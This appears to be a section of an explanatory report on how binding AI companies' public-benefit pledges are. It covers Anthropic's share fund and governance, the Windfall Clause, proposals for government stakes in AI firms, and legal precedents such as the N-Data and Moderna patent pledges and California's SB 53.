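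The listing then diluted the fund's stake from 5% to roughly 4.5%. Anthropic's offering covered 1.127 billion shares (Anthropic, 2026), and seven technology companies bought another $26 billion of stock privately (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). Most of these shares were new.

Anthropic's fund holds Class N shares, which have the same claim on profits as ordinary shares but generally no vote. They are unrelated to OpenAI's Class N stock, which gives control of OpenAI's board. The fund can give its shares to other organisations, or sell them and give away the money.

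Until it does, the public has received nothing. Anthropic owns the whole fund, and the sole owner of such an entity can normally rewrite its rules or dissolve it, so Anthropic could take the shares back unless the fund's rules prevent this. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told Pollard and Grantham-Philips in October that the plan "reflects more of an intention to do things in the future" than a present act. Anthropic has since moved the shares, but his description is still mostly right.

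### How the extra 2% works

The prospectus sets the baseline at the offer price of $83. The first milestone is 50% above that, at $124.50, and each later one is 50% above the one before, so the next two are $186.75 and $280.13. At a share price of P, the number of milestones reached is the largest whole number n for which 83 × 1.5ⁿ is no more than P.

The October announcement could also have meant one step for every increase of 50% of the original value, which would put the milestones at $124.50, $166, $207.50 and so on. The difference between the two readings is large if Anthropic does well. The table assumes the board adds the full 2% each time, the fund sells nothing, and there is no dilution.

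| Share price | Milestones reached | Fund's largest possible stake | Value of that stake | Largest stake if steps did not compound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $83 (offer price) | 0 | 5% | $70 billion | 5% |
| $166 (doubled) | 1 | 7% | $197 billion | 9% |
| $332 (quadrupled) | 3 | 11% | $619 billion | 17% |

The shares must close above the milestone on at least 90 of the last 120 trading days, and their average price over the ten days before the contribution must also be above it. These conditions prevent a brief jump in the price from triggering a contribution. This is a sensible precaution, because each contribution reduces other stockholders' percentage ownership of the company.

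The plan's weakness is that the board decides each time whether to add any shares, up to a maximum of 2%. Anthropic could quadruple in value and leave the fund with only its original shares. The company compared the plan with pay packages that give executives more stock as a company grows, but those executives have contracts and can sue for the stock. Nobody has a similar right to the extra 2%.

OpenAI's foundation holds a warrant entitling it to shares if OpenAI's share price rises tenfold, and OpenAI cannot simply decide to withhold them. The foundation's right is therefore firmer than that of Anthropic's fund, though its reward is more distant. If Anthropic's share price rose tenfold, it would pass five milestones, and the fund could own up to 15% of the company.

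The first decision would already cost about $42 billion, the value of 2% of Anthropic at $124.50 a share. Directors who approved the contribution would have to defend it to investors who could see exactly what it cost them.

### Why Anthropic chose an LLC

The fund is a limited liability company (LLC), a form of business that its owners can run largely as they like. A private foundation would have to pay out at least 5% of its assets each year, or about $3.5 billion on $70 billion, but an LLC has no minimum. A foundation must also publish a tax return that lists its grants, which an LLC need not do. Since Anthropic is now a listed company, very large gifts should appear in its accounts, but it could report them as a total without naming every recipient.

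Anthropic chose an LLC mainly because an LLC can give in more ways than a charity can. The company's example is workers who lose their livelihoods to AI, a problem it has already committed $200 million to studying and addressing. It said the fund might make "direct distributions to specific populations". Mittendorf said an LLC could make some payments to individuals that a charity could not. Charities do give cash to people in need, but it would be hard for one to pay every former translator, for example, regardless of their savings.

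He also pointed out that this freedom makes it harder to tell whether the public is benefiting. A grant to a malaria charity is plainly philanthropic, but a payment to workers who then spend it on Claude subscriptions might be partly marketing.

Anthropic does not seem to have chosen an LLC to save tax. It can claim a deduction only when the fund passes shares to a public charity, whereas a foundation might have offered an immediate tax benefit. Anthropic has also promised not to use the fund's Anthropic shares for lobbying or political donations. Tax law bars charities from supporting candidates and limits their lobbying, but Anthropic imposed this restriction on itself.

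For now, Anthropic's board decides what the fund gives away. Once the board approves separate rules for the fund, four managers will take over:

- Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive
- Daniela Amodei, its president
- Jack Clark, another co-founder
- Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, which works to improve health care in poorer countries

Shah's experience is relevant to sharing benefits across borders, but Anthropic's founders will outnumber him three to one. Phil Buchanan, president of the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed the pledge but warned Anthropic against the "arrogance" of earlier technology billionaires who assumed that business skill would make them wise philanthropists. He recommended supporting existing, effective nonprofits.

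Anthropic could keep the LLC's flexibility and still bind itself. Delaware law allows an LLC's governing agreement to give rights to people outside the company. The agreement could set a minimum payout, require the fund to publish its grants, and let a named outsider, such as an independent charity, sue if the managers ignored either rule. Anthropic said in October that it would explain the fund's governance in the coming months, so it still has time to include such terms.

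### What makes up the 20%

Anthropic says that it, its founders and its employees have together committed roughly 20% of the company's shares to the public good. Only a quarter of those shares are in the fund.

The seven co-founders also promised to give away 80% of their holdings, which Fortune described as 80% of their wealth. Lichtenberg reported that each of them owns about 240 million shares, or 1.68 billion in total. Eighty percent of that is about 1.34 billion shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price and about 8% of the company based on the June share count.

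That leaves about 7% for employees. When they pledge shares to charity, Anthropic issues Class N shares to match the gift. About half the staff take part.

| Part of the 20% | Approximate share of Anthropic | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | 5% | Anthropic has transferred the shares to a subsidiary it owns |
| Co-founders' pledge | 8% | Voluntary, and each founder can withdraw |
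| Employees' gifts and company matching | 7% | Depends on employees' pledges and the company's programme |

The figures for founders and employees are estimates because Anthropic gave only the rounded total. The possible 2% additions would be in addition to that total.

The matching programme is the only part that has cost Anthropic much so far. It cost $2.1 billion in the first nine months of 2026, about 6% of the company's operating expenses. Anthropic issued 30.6 million matching shares in the first quarter and another 28 million after September. Those two batches make up only about 0.35% of the company, so most of the 7% must come from other matching shares and employees' own pledges.

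The founders' pledge is the largest and least secure part. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that the pledge is not legally binding and that the timing, size and recipients of any gifts will depend on each founder's circumstances, taxes and the market. American courts sometimes enforce a written pledge to a particular charity, but no charity has a legal claim based on a general intention to give to good causes.

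### What Delaware requires of a public benefit corporation

As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its stockholders' interests, the interests of people it affects, and the public benefit stated in its charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the first public version of its prospectus, defines this benefit as building and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term good.

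The purpose in Anthropic's charter concerns how the company develops AI and does not mention sharing the proceeds. A board that never gave away a share could argue that it was fulfilling the purpose by building safe models. Anthropic has also changed the wording before. Willison (2026) found that the 2021 charter included the phrase "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity".

Delaware's corporation law gives directors wide discretion. A balancing decision is lawful if the directors are informed, have no conflict of interest and choose something that a person of sound judgment could approve. The company must report to its stockholders at least every two years on how it has promoted the public benefit, but the law does not require it to publish the report or have anyone check it. Anthropic has said it will soon publish a public benefit report.

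Stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty only if they own, individually or together, at least 2% of the company's shares or, for a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. Before Anthropic's listing, a suit would have required about $28 billion of stock at the offer price. Now about 24,100 shares are enough. The listing therefore made it far easier to sue, at least for people with a few million dollars.

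Under the law, directors expressly owe no duty to members of the public because of their interest in the stated benefit. A laid-off translator could be someone Anthropic's fund is meant to help and still have no claim. A person who owned $2 million of Anthropic stock could sue as a stockholder, but would have to prove that no sensible board could have given so little. Charity law, by contrast, makes an attorney general responsible for acting for the beneficiaries.

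The public benefit corporation form is more useful as protection for a generous board. Directors of an ordinary company who gave away $42 billion of its stock would risk a lawsuit from investors, but Anthropic's directors have a much better defence. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, made a similar point about Twitter in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). Twitter's directors had little choice but to sell when Elon Musk offered far more than their advisers thought the company was worth, even if they thought he would run it badly. Directors of a public benefit corporation can weigh such concerns against the price.

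There is little precedent for how they would use this freedom. Publicly traded public benefit corporations include the glasses retailer Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, both far smaller than Anthropic. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that "the real test emerges if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly".

### The trust and the founders' share

Whether the fund receives its extra 2% depends on the board, so it matters who chooses the directors. Two separate groups elect Anthropic's seven directors.

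The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has up to five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, elects four members of the company's board. It holds a single Class T share that carries this right and no claim on profits. Shah chairs the trust. The other trustees in October were Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The trustees choose their own successors and serve one-year, indefinitely renewable terms. According to Zinner, filling one of the four board seats also requires a further approval.

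The founders effectively elect the other three directors. A company they own together holds the only Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the general stockholder vote however many shares Anthropic issues. If no majority of the founders agrees, its votes are cast the way public stockholders vote. The share disappears if the company has fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. Public stockholders hold the other 49.9% of the vote, so they normally cannot outvote the founders.

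Lichtenberg pointed out that the founders' share would let Anthropic's founders give away 98% of their stock and keep their say over the controlling vote. This helps their giving pledge, because they cannot cite fear of losing the company as a reason to delay. Similarly, OpenAI's foundation can sell its stake without losing its power over OpenAI's board. The drawback is that the seven founders keep this power after giving up most of their financial interest in using it well.

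Formally, the trust has more power than the founders, since four directors can outvote three. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders could overrule the trust if employees supported them. Employees have their own class of shares, which vote on certain limited matters. He expected the founders to run the company indefinitely and the trust to take over only when enough founders had left.

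Independent overseers have lost this kind of contest before. Ben & Jerry's had an independent board to protect its social mission while Unilever, a consumer-goods company, owned it. Unilever's shares fell by more than a fifth in the six months after a boycott began in July 2021 (Fortune, 2026). Unilever later removed Ben & Jerry's chief executive after a political dispute, and eventually spun off its ice cream businesses. Anthropic's trust is in a stronger position because it elects most of the parent company's board, and those directors can dismiss the chief executive. But the trust has not yet had to defend a decision that cost investors tens of billions of dollars.

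The trust's influence over the fund will also shrink. The board now controls the fund's spending, and directors chosen by the trust hold a majority on it. When the four managers take over, Shah will be the only one from the trust. This change gives the founders more power, although moving control away from the board would normally make a fund more independent.

### What a prospectus adds to a promise

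Anthropic's October blog post left out the baseline, but the prospectus gave it, along with the exact number of shares and the test for each milestone. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, said that announcing the fund before the listing helped investors "know what they're buying". Outsiders can also compare the figures in the prospectus with Anthropic's later accounts.

The prospectus also has legal force that a blog post lacks. If it contains a materially false statement, people who bought the shares can sue for their losses, usually without proving that the company meant to deceive them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal markets regulator, could also act. Anthropic's claim to have transferred the 846.8 million shares, for example, would have been false if it had never transferred them.

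But this law punishes a company for misleading investors, not for changing its mind later. Google's 2004 prospectus prominently featured the motto "Don't Be Evil," which never bound the company. The more clearly a company discloses that a promise is weak, the safer it is if it breaks the promise. Anthropic's lawyers were more careful than Google's and warned in the prospectus that the founders can withdraw their pledge and that the board may decline to add shares, so an investor could hardly complain if either happened.

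Anthropic also warned investors that its public benefit decisions could reduce revenue, raise costs and lower earnings per share, and that charities selling donated stock could push down the price. These warnings show why investors are poor enforcers of a benefit pledge. If Anthropic never added the extra 2%, or took back the fund's shares, its other stockholders would own a larger part of the company. They could sue over a false prospectus, but would probably have no loss to claim.

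Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the industry, accused Anthropic of trying to win public favour "while still holding control and resisting disclosure". The prospectus gives the terms of the share plan in detail, which partly addresses his complaint about disclosure. His complaint about control still holds, because Anthropic's board and founders decide how much the fund receives and when it pays out.

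## The Windfall Clause and proposals for public stakes in AI companies

Each time Anthropic's value rises by half, its board can decide whether to give the public benefit fund more shares. A Windfall Clause would settle that kind of question years in advance. It is a contract in which an AI company agrees, while enormous profits are still unlikely, to give away a rising share of any it later makes. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues proposed it in *The Windfall Clause* (2020), a report for GovAI, which was then part of the University of Oxford. OpenAI helped fund the work.

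### What a company would owe

The payment depends on the company's pre-tax profit as a share of gross world product, the output of the whole world economy. A fixed dollar threshold could look enormous when the company signs and ordinary 30 years later, especially if AI makes the economy grow quickly. The report's illustrative schedule works like income tax brackets:

| Annual profit as a share of world output | Share of the profit in this bracket that the company gives away |
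|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Suppose a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). It would owe:

- nothing on the first $268 billion
- 1% of the next $2.412 trillion, or $24.12 billion
- 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion, or $464 billion

The total is $488.12 billion, a little under 10% of its profit.

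At today's profits, the clause would cost companies very little. World output is now roughly $120 trillion a year, so a company that earned $150 billion would owe 1% of its profit above $120 billion, or $300 million. The 20% rate would start at $1.2 trillion of annual profit, which is most of Anthropic's market value on its first day of trading. O'Keefe and colleagues found no company that had ever earned enough to reach that bracket.

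The 1% bracket raises little money, but it has a legal purpose. A company that has made small payments for years would find it hard to argue later that it never meant to be bound. Recipients would also get practice handling the money before the sums became huge.

### Why American law probably allows it

Directors of a Delaware company must act in the company's interests, but courts there let them give to charity if the gift is reasonable. The courts use the limit on tax deductions for corporate donations, 10% of taxable income, as a guide. They have been lenient in practice. In one case they approved a settlement that included a donation to a museum, even though the two sides disagreed about whether the gift was 7% of the company's net income or as much as 17%.

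A payment of $488 billion a year would be far harder to defend as an ordinary donation. O'Keefe and colleagues argued that a court should instead look at the promise's expected cost when the directors made it. They compared the promise to the stock options Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when investors valued the company at $100 million. The options eventually earned him more than $5.3 billion before tax. That would have been absurd pay for running a company that size, but nobody knew in 2005 that the options would be worth so much.

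"The Windfall Clause" estimates the clause's expected cost to a company in 2019 at $649 million. It assumes a 1% chance that the company will owe $488 billion every year from 2060, and it discounts future payments at 10% a year. Its formula multiplies by 0.9 for each year of delay, whereas the usual method divides by 1.1 and gives about $1.1 billion. Either figure is modest for a large company, since Gilead Sciences gave away $447 million in 2015 alone.

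The argument is weaker for a leading developer in 2026. If a company had a 20% chance of owing the same amount every year starting ten years from now, the expected cost would be about $414 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues anticipated this and called the project time-sensitive, because a company with a clear prospect of a windfall has much less reason to sign. However, OpenAI and Anthropic are now public benefit corporations, which gives their directors more freedom to be generous.

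The contract also needs a second party, which the report calls a distributor, meaning a trust or charity that would receive the money and pass it on. If the distributor takes on duties in return, such as setting up programmes and publicising the gifts, the agreement is an ordinary contract. Some American courts will enforce a promise to a charity without such duties, although California and New York require the charity to have acted on the promise.

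### What a court could award, and to whom

A valid contract may still be worth little if the company breaks it early. Suppose a developer signs the clause and then, five years before any windfall, sells its most promising technology to a company that has not signed. If the distributor sued for breach of contract, an English court would try to put it in the financial position it would have been in had the developer kept to the clause, which would mean awarding a share of profits that nobody has earned yet. Other common-law countries follow broadly similar rules.

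The distributor would have to persuade a judge that the technology had a real chance of earning more than 1% of world output. The developer would hold most of the evidence. If the judge thought the chance was merely speculative, the distributor would get nothing for it.

The court could instead order the developer to perform the contract, but English courts usually refuse in three situations that could easily arise here: when the distributor gave nothing in return for the promise, when money would be an adequate remedy, and when the order would make the developer break a contract with a buyer who had acted in good faith.

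A developer might therefore find it cheaper to break its promise. If it owed $488 billion and thought the distributor had a 30% chance of recovering that amount, a breach would cost it $146 billion on average, plus legal fees and any harm to its reputation. The problem is much smaller once the profits are in the company's accounts, because a court can then calculate the debt from the schedule.

Better drafting would help somewhat. The two sides could agree to have a panel of experts value any loss, though the developer would presumably push for experts who are sceptical about AI. They could also state that a windfall is a realistic prospect, but an English court might treat the resulting damages as a penalty and refuse to enforce the term. Promising a special class of shares instead of money looks more robust, because courts are more willing to order a company to hand over something that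 the other side cannot buy elsewhere.

Any damages would go to the distributor, and a worker who had lost a job to AI could not sue for a share. Who runs the distributor is therefore very important, because trustees appointed by the developer may never bring a case. O'Keefe and colleagues suggested that some or all individuals could have standing to challenge how a distributor manages the money, but that would not by itself let them make the company pay.

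### Ways to avoid paying

A company could try to move its profits to a subsidiary that has not signed the Windfall Clause. This is fairly easy to prevent, because the contract can cover the whole corporate group and use its consolidated accounts. A company also cannot lawfully avoid payment by first distributing all its money as dividends, because dividends must come from what is left after its debts, including its debt under the clause.

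Selling the technology to a company that hasn't signed the clause is a harder problem. O'Keefe and colleagues replied that the sale price would count as profit, so the seller would owe a share of it and its shareholders would gain nothing by selling below the technology's true value. That works if the price reflects what the technology will earn. Suppose the company's main shareholders privately think a division is worth $3 trillion while everyone else thinks it is worth $200 billion. They could have the company exchange the division for $200 billion of the buyer's shares and distribute those shares to its shareholders, who would later collect most of the windfall through the buyer. The distributor would have to prove what the shareholders knew at the time of the sale.

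A growing company can also keep its profits low by spending heavily on data centres. The report discusses using market value as the trigger instead, because directors can hardly push down the share price without angering investors. But the company might then owe money in a year when it made a loss. Paying in shares would avoid that problem, and Anthropic's fund uses both a share-price trigger and payment in shares.

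### Effects on races between developers

Investors might prefer a company that has not signed the Windfall Clause, since it can offer them all of any windfall. That would put the more public-spirited developers at a disadvantage. To address this, O'Keefe and colleagues suggested that signatories could pay in shares that rank behind those of new investors. They also wrote that the clause might not be worth pursuing if it unavoidably created bad incentives.

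The 2023 essay *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* objects instead that a badly designed clause might let the chief executive choose which causes receive half of the profits, which in an ordinary company go to many shareholders, including pension funds. One commenter gave the example of a chief executive who owns 10% of the company and so would get 10% of the profits without the clause. With it, they would keep 5% and control another 50% that must go to charity. Someone with strong political views might well prefer the second arrangement, and would then race harder to win it.

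The essay recommends naming the beneficiaries in advance, ideally the same ones for every company. That seems right, and it would also help enforcement, because a named beneficiary has a reason to sue. In the original report's sketches, the money goes to outside bodies, so the essay's objection is mainly to what companies might do in practice.

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, used a mathematical model to ask whether a clause could make a race safer. In the model, safety work slows a company down, and the winner's level of safety is the probability of avoiding a disaster. Companies dislike losing to a rival, and the model measures this "enmity" as a fraction of how much they would dislike a disaster. When every company knows how far ahead the leader is, the leader chooses:

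safety = lead ÷ enmity (up to a maximum of 1)

The winner can take more safety precautions if it has a bigger lead, but all companies take fewer as enmity grows. A clause reduces enmity because the winner no longer keeps the whole prize. If the winner gives away a share p, and companies consider such donations a fraction w as bad as a disaster, enmity is multiplied by (1 − p) ÷ (1 − pw).

For example, take a lead of 0.2, enmity of 0.5 and w of 0.2:

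| Share of the prize pledged | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| 10% | 56% |
| 50% | 28% |
| 65% | Under 1% |

With a 50% pledge, both companies are better off than with no clause, because each gets a smaller share of the prize but will probably survive to enjoy it, which they probably wouldn't without the clause. Bova and colleagues found that this was true in a wide range of cases, and that companies gained most from joining when the race was most dangerous.

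But these benefits come from very large pledges. In the $5 trillion example, a company following the Windfall Clause's own schedule would give away about 10% of its profit, which would lower the probability of disaster by only four percentage points. A clause cheap enough for companies to sign might do almost nothing for safety.

The model also makes some generous assumptions. The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, which today would have to include the Chinese developers. In the model, a disaster wipes out the prize for every company equally, so none can profit from a risky launch that mostly harms other people. The model also assumes that the winner pays. Bova and colleagues found that companies usually would not want to leave once they knew who was ahead. But a company that had already won safely would save a great deal of money by refusing to pay, and whether anyone could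 stop it would depend on the remedies problem.

### Whether any company has signed

No major AI developer is known to have signed a Windfall Clause. In the discussion under the 2023 essay, its author knew of no company that had signed something similar and set up a legally binding trust for it. A company could have signed quietly since then, but this is unlikely because the main benefit of signing is goodwill from the public and employees.

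The closest real example was OpenAI's former cap on investors' profits, which O'Keefe and colleagues listed as a possible variation on their idea.

### Proposals for a public stake

Public ownership would give people a share of AI companies now, before any windfall. OpenAI's *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) suggested a "public wealth fund" to give every citizen, including those who own no investments, a stake in growth from AI. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) describes the plan as a response to risks such as workforce disruption. OpenAI's document is a policy paper and does not oblige the company to contribute anything.

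President Trump took up the idea in June, saying that the federal government might take stakes in leading AI companies, and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reported that OpenAI would donate shares under the proposed fund and that Anthropic was staying out. Trump told reporters that "the American public essentially becomes a partner". Hale's *'It would make 'em rich'* (2026) reported that he was still exploring the idea later that month.

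The Trump administration had already taken stakes in Intel and IBM, but Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, pointed out that no legal mechanism existed for giving the public shares in AI companies. The government got its Intel shares in 2025 in exchange for chip subsidies. An AI company without such a subsidy would have to give away or sell its shares.

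On 2 July the Financial Times reported that Sam Altman was suggesting that each leading AI company give 5% of its equity to American sovereign funds (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*). At the $850 billion valuation that Stan used, 5% of OpenAI was worth $42.5 billion, or about $125 for each American.

Senator Bernie Sanders wants ten times that share. His American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would impose a one-time 50% tax, paid in stock, on AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales. Companies with other lines of business would have to separate them from AI so that only the AI business was taxed. A seven-member board, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the shares and could oppose decisions that threatened large numbers of jobs. Sanders said he wanted to go further than Altman and give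 the public "the ability to stand up and say no".

*US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands* (McNeal, 2026) gives the fund's estimated value as $7 trillion. The bill would allow the government to spend 5% of that each year, or $350 billion, roughly $1,000 per person. But the fund could never sell its shares, so Sanders expects the money to come from dividends. Other shareholders own the other half and would get the same dividends, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year in total. Sanders acknowledged that many of them make no profit. The $1,000 payments therefore look very unlikely in the early years.

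Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, favoured more conventional methods. In a June essay he suggested that taxes on relevant companies or on capital gains could pay for a basic income if AI permanently reduced the demand for workers. In an earlier paper, also called *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) conceded that taxation might be better overall, but thought it would be easier to persuade a few companies than a political majority.

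None of these plans gives the public a stake yet. Sanders's bill has not become law, and Roll Call considered it unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. It will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and Sanders would have to reintroduce it. The 5% stake was still under discussion in July's reports, with no agreed terms. All of these funds would pay only Americans, whereas a Windfall Clause could send money anywhere.

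### A government that owns what it regulates

A government that owns part of an AI company loses money when it regulates that company strictly. Abdullahi (2026) raised this conflict of interest about the OpenAI proposal in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*. Kimball (2026) objected in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* that Sanders's plan would give the government a reason to make sure the companies never fail.

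Suppose a new safety rule cut the value of AI companies by 10%. A fund with 5% of OpenAI would lose about $4 billion, a loss Congress would hardly notice. Sanders's fund would lose $700 billion, and everyone's annual payment could fall from $1,000 to $900. Voters who might otherwise support the rule would have a personal reason to oppose it.

The federal government already takes 21% of corporate profits in tax, so it has a financial interest in AI companies even without shares. A 5% stake adds fairly little to that. But the government collects tax whichever company succeeds, whereas as a shareholder in OpenAI it would do better if OpenAI beat its competitors. If all the leading companies contributed, as Altman suggests, the government would have less reason to favour one over another, but it would still have a reason to protect them from newcomers.

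South Africa had a similar conflict when it sold only 30% of Telkom and remained its main owner. State ownership may not explain why Telkom's penalties were so low, but it gave officials no added reason to raise them.

Sanders's bill would ban the fund from bailing out AI companies, which is the most obvious danger, but the government could still help them through contracts, tariffs or weak enforcement. Non-voting shares held by an independent body would reduce the temptation to interfere, but they would also remove the public control that Sanders considers the point of the bill. A strict rule would still affect people's payments in the same way.

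### What a company or a later government could undo

| Form | What the company could undo | What a later government could undo |
|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | It could break the contract early, sell the technology, or get a friendly distributor to release it | It could tax the windfall heavily before the distributor received much |
| Gift of shares to an independent owner | It could not take the shares back, but it could withhold dividends | It could tax the shares, but taking them would probably require compensation |
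| Gift of shares to the government | The same as for an independent owner | It could sell the shares or change how it spends the money |
| Statute | It could not cancel the duty, but it could lobby, restructure or sue | Congress could repeal the law or redirect the money |

A completed gift of shares to an independent owner is the hardest of these to reverse. The owner already has the shares, so it does not have to prove what future profits would have been. Anthropic's gift does not yet qualify, because the company still owns its fund.

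A statute leaves companies the least choice and can bind developers that would never volunteer. But O'Keefe and colleagues warned that companies could sue for compensation under the Constitution if the government simply took shares. Sanders calls his transfer a tax, which may help against such claims, but a tax of half a company's stock would be challenged in court. Even if the tax survived, a later Congress could spend the proceeds on something else, as Brazil's government did with most of its telecom fund.

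## Company pledges tested in law: patents, AI safety rules and data-centre electricity

A developer that signed a Windfall Clause might try to escape it by selling its technology to a company that had not signed. In 2008 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) dealt with a much smaller version of this problem, involving network patents and a $1,000 licence fee.

### The promise that followed the patents

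In 1994 the chip maker National Semiconductor owned patents on NWay, a method that lets two devices on a wired network agree on the best settings for communicating. The IEEE, an engineering body, was writing a new version of the Ethernet standard. National told the IEEE that if the standard used NWay, any manufacturer could have a permanent licence for a single payment of $1,000. The IEEE adopted NWay, and nearly every computer sold in the United States came to use Ethernet.

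National later transferred the patents to another company, Vertical. According to Foley & Lardner's *Federal Trade Commission Takes Jurisdiction of Intellectual Property Practices*, existing licences and other encumbrances still applied under the transfer agreement. In late 2001 Vertical identified 64 manufacturers that used NWay and had never paid. At the promised price, they owed only $64,000 in total. Vertical demanded much more, and in March 2002 it wrote to the IEEE claiming to replace the old promise.

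Vertical then sued several companies. In 2003 it passed the patents to Negotiated Data Solutions (N-Data), a licensing firm owned by Vertical's outside patent lawyer, according to the law firm Willkie (2008). N-Data knew about the 1994 promise and refused to honour it.

The FTC (2008) alleged that N-Data could charge high royalties only because manufacturers had already built their products around the standard and could not easily switch. The FTC relied on section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair methods of competition and unfair business practices, so it did not have to show that N-Data had a contract with anyone or had broken the Sherman Act, the main antitrust law. Under the settlement, N-Data could not enforce the patents against a manufacturer without first offering it a licence based on the 1994 terms. Each violation of the final order could cost N-Data $11,000.

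The commissioners split three to two. Chairman Deborah Platt Majoras objected that nobody had tricked the IEEE into choosing NWay, and that the majority had set no limit on what counts as "unfair". She also opposed using consumer-protection law to help large companies. These are serious objections, but no court ruled on them, because N-Data settled without admitting it had broken the law. The FTC made the order final in September 2008.

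N-Data's case is still a useful precedent for AI. If OpenAI sold its education business and the buyer started charging teachers before June 2027, the FTC could argue that the buyer knew about the promise and was exploiting schools that had already built their lessons around ChatGPT. Majoras's point about large companies would be weaker in that case. But OpenAI asked teachers for nothing in return for its promise, whereas National had named a price and benefited from the adoption of its technology.

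### Moderna's Covid patents

On 8 October 2020 the American vaccine maker Moderna announced that "while the pandemic continues" it would not enforce its Covid patents against companies making vaccines to fight it. On 7 March 2022 it changed the terms, saying it would never enforce the patents against vaccines made solely for 92 low- and middle-income countries but expected companies supplying other countries to respect them. Later that year it sued Pfizer and BioNTech, whose joint vaccine reportedly earned more than $75 billion between 2021 and mid-2024, according to Wolters Kluwer's *This may hurt a bit…*.

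In *Pfizer, Inc and BioNTech SE v Modernatx, Inc* (2024), Pfizer and BioNTech argued that the pledge protected them until 5 May 2023, when the World Health Organization (WHO) received advice that the global emergency was over. Mr Justice Richards ruled on this defence in the High Court of England and Wales.

Moderna argued that the pledge could not apply to rivals who already had a vaccine in development and believed they were using their own technology. The judge replied that it covered anyone making vaccines against the pandemic, and that companies often cannot be sure whether they are infringing a patent. He also held that telling people you will not enforce a patent amounts to consenting to their use of it, since a patent is essentially a right to stop others from using an invention. Pfizer and BioNTech therefore had Moderna's consent for 17 months, until March 2022.

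However, Moderna could withdraw its consent unless a contract prevented it. Pfizer and BioNTech said that the pledge was an offer to the world, which they had accepted by making vaccines, much as Louisa Carlill accepted the Carbolic Smoke Ball Company's offer by using its flu remedy. The judge applied the law of Massachusetts and found no contract, for several reasons:

- Moderna had made no offer, because its announcement ended with a paragraph describing its forward-looking statements as "neither promises nor guarantees".
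- The announcement gave no way to tell when the pandemic was over, which also suggested that Moderna did not mean to be bound.
- Pfizer and BioNTech had not accepted any offer or given anything in exchange for one. They had agreed to supply Britain with 30 million doses three months before the pledge, and did not claim that it had influenced them.

American listed companies routinely attach a paragraph like Moderna's to their press releases. A 1995 law protects them from some investor lawsuits over forecasts that turn out wrong, if they identify the forecasts and warn of the risks. In *Moderna's U.K. Vaccine Patent Pledge Cut Short by Boilerplate*, Contreras (2024), a law professor at the University of Utah, criticised the judge for letting this standard wording end the pledge 14 months early. He warned that many industries depend on patent pledges and would suffer if companies could withdraw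 them at will.

Contreras is right that the ruling would make it very hard to enforce promises in press releases. But without the paragraph, Pfizer would still have had to show that it accepted an offer and gave something in return. Contreras also argued that Pfizer could prove it had relied on the pledge, because it would have priced its vaccine differently if it had expected to pay Moderna a royalty. That may be true, but Pfizer and BioNTech told the English court they were not claiming reliance.

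The later appeals in Britain did not concern the pledge. The Court of Appeal upheld the validity of one Moderna patent in August 2025, and the UK Supreme Court refused permission for a further appeal that December in *BioNTech Manufacturing GmbH and another v ModernaTX Inc and others* (2025). Klos (2025), in *Moderna and Freshfields win against BioNTech and Pfizer*, described the separate trial over the pledge as concluded. An American court could still take a different view, since Moderna's lawsuit against BioNTech and Pfizer in Massachusetts was outstanding at the end of 2025, according to *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note in Moderna's annual report.

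Moderna's newer promise to the 92 poorer countries might be harder to withdraw, because the 2022 text that the judge attached to his ruling contains the word "never" and has no paragraph disclaiming promises. A manufacturer that built a factory in reliance on that promise would have a much better argument than Pfizer did. Anthropic, now a listed company, has the same reason as Moderna to attach a disclaimer to its announcements. For a benefit pledge to be binding, Anthropic would need to exempt it from the disclaimer.

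### California's publish-and-comply rule

A statute can make a company's own statements binding without these arguments about offer and acceptance. California's SB 53 does this for AI safety. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies that train the most powerful models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must write a framework for managing catastrophic risks, publish it on its website and follow it.

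The law lists subjects that the framework must cover but lets the company decide most of what it will do about them. If a developer writes in its framework that it will test every new model for the ability to help make biological weapons, and then releases a model without that test, it has broken the law, even though no statute required the test.

An analysis for the California Legislature lists penalties of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. They apply to developers that depart from their own framework, fail to publish required documents or make prohibited statements. Only the state attorney general can sue for these penalties. Legislators had earlier cut the maximum from $10 million and exempted statements made reasonably and in good faith.

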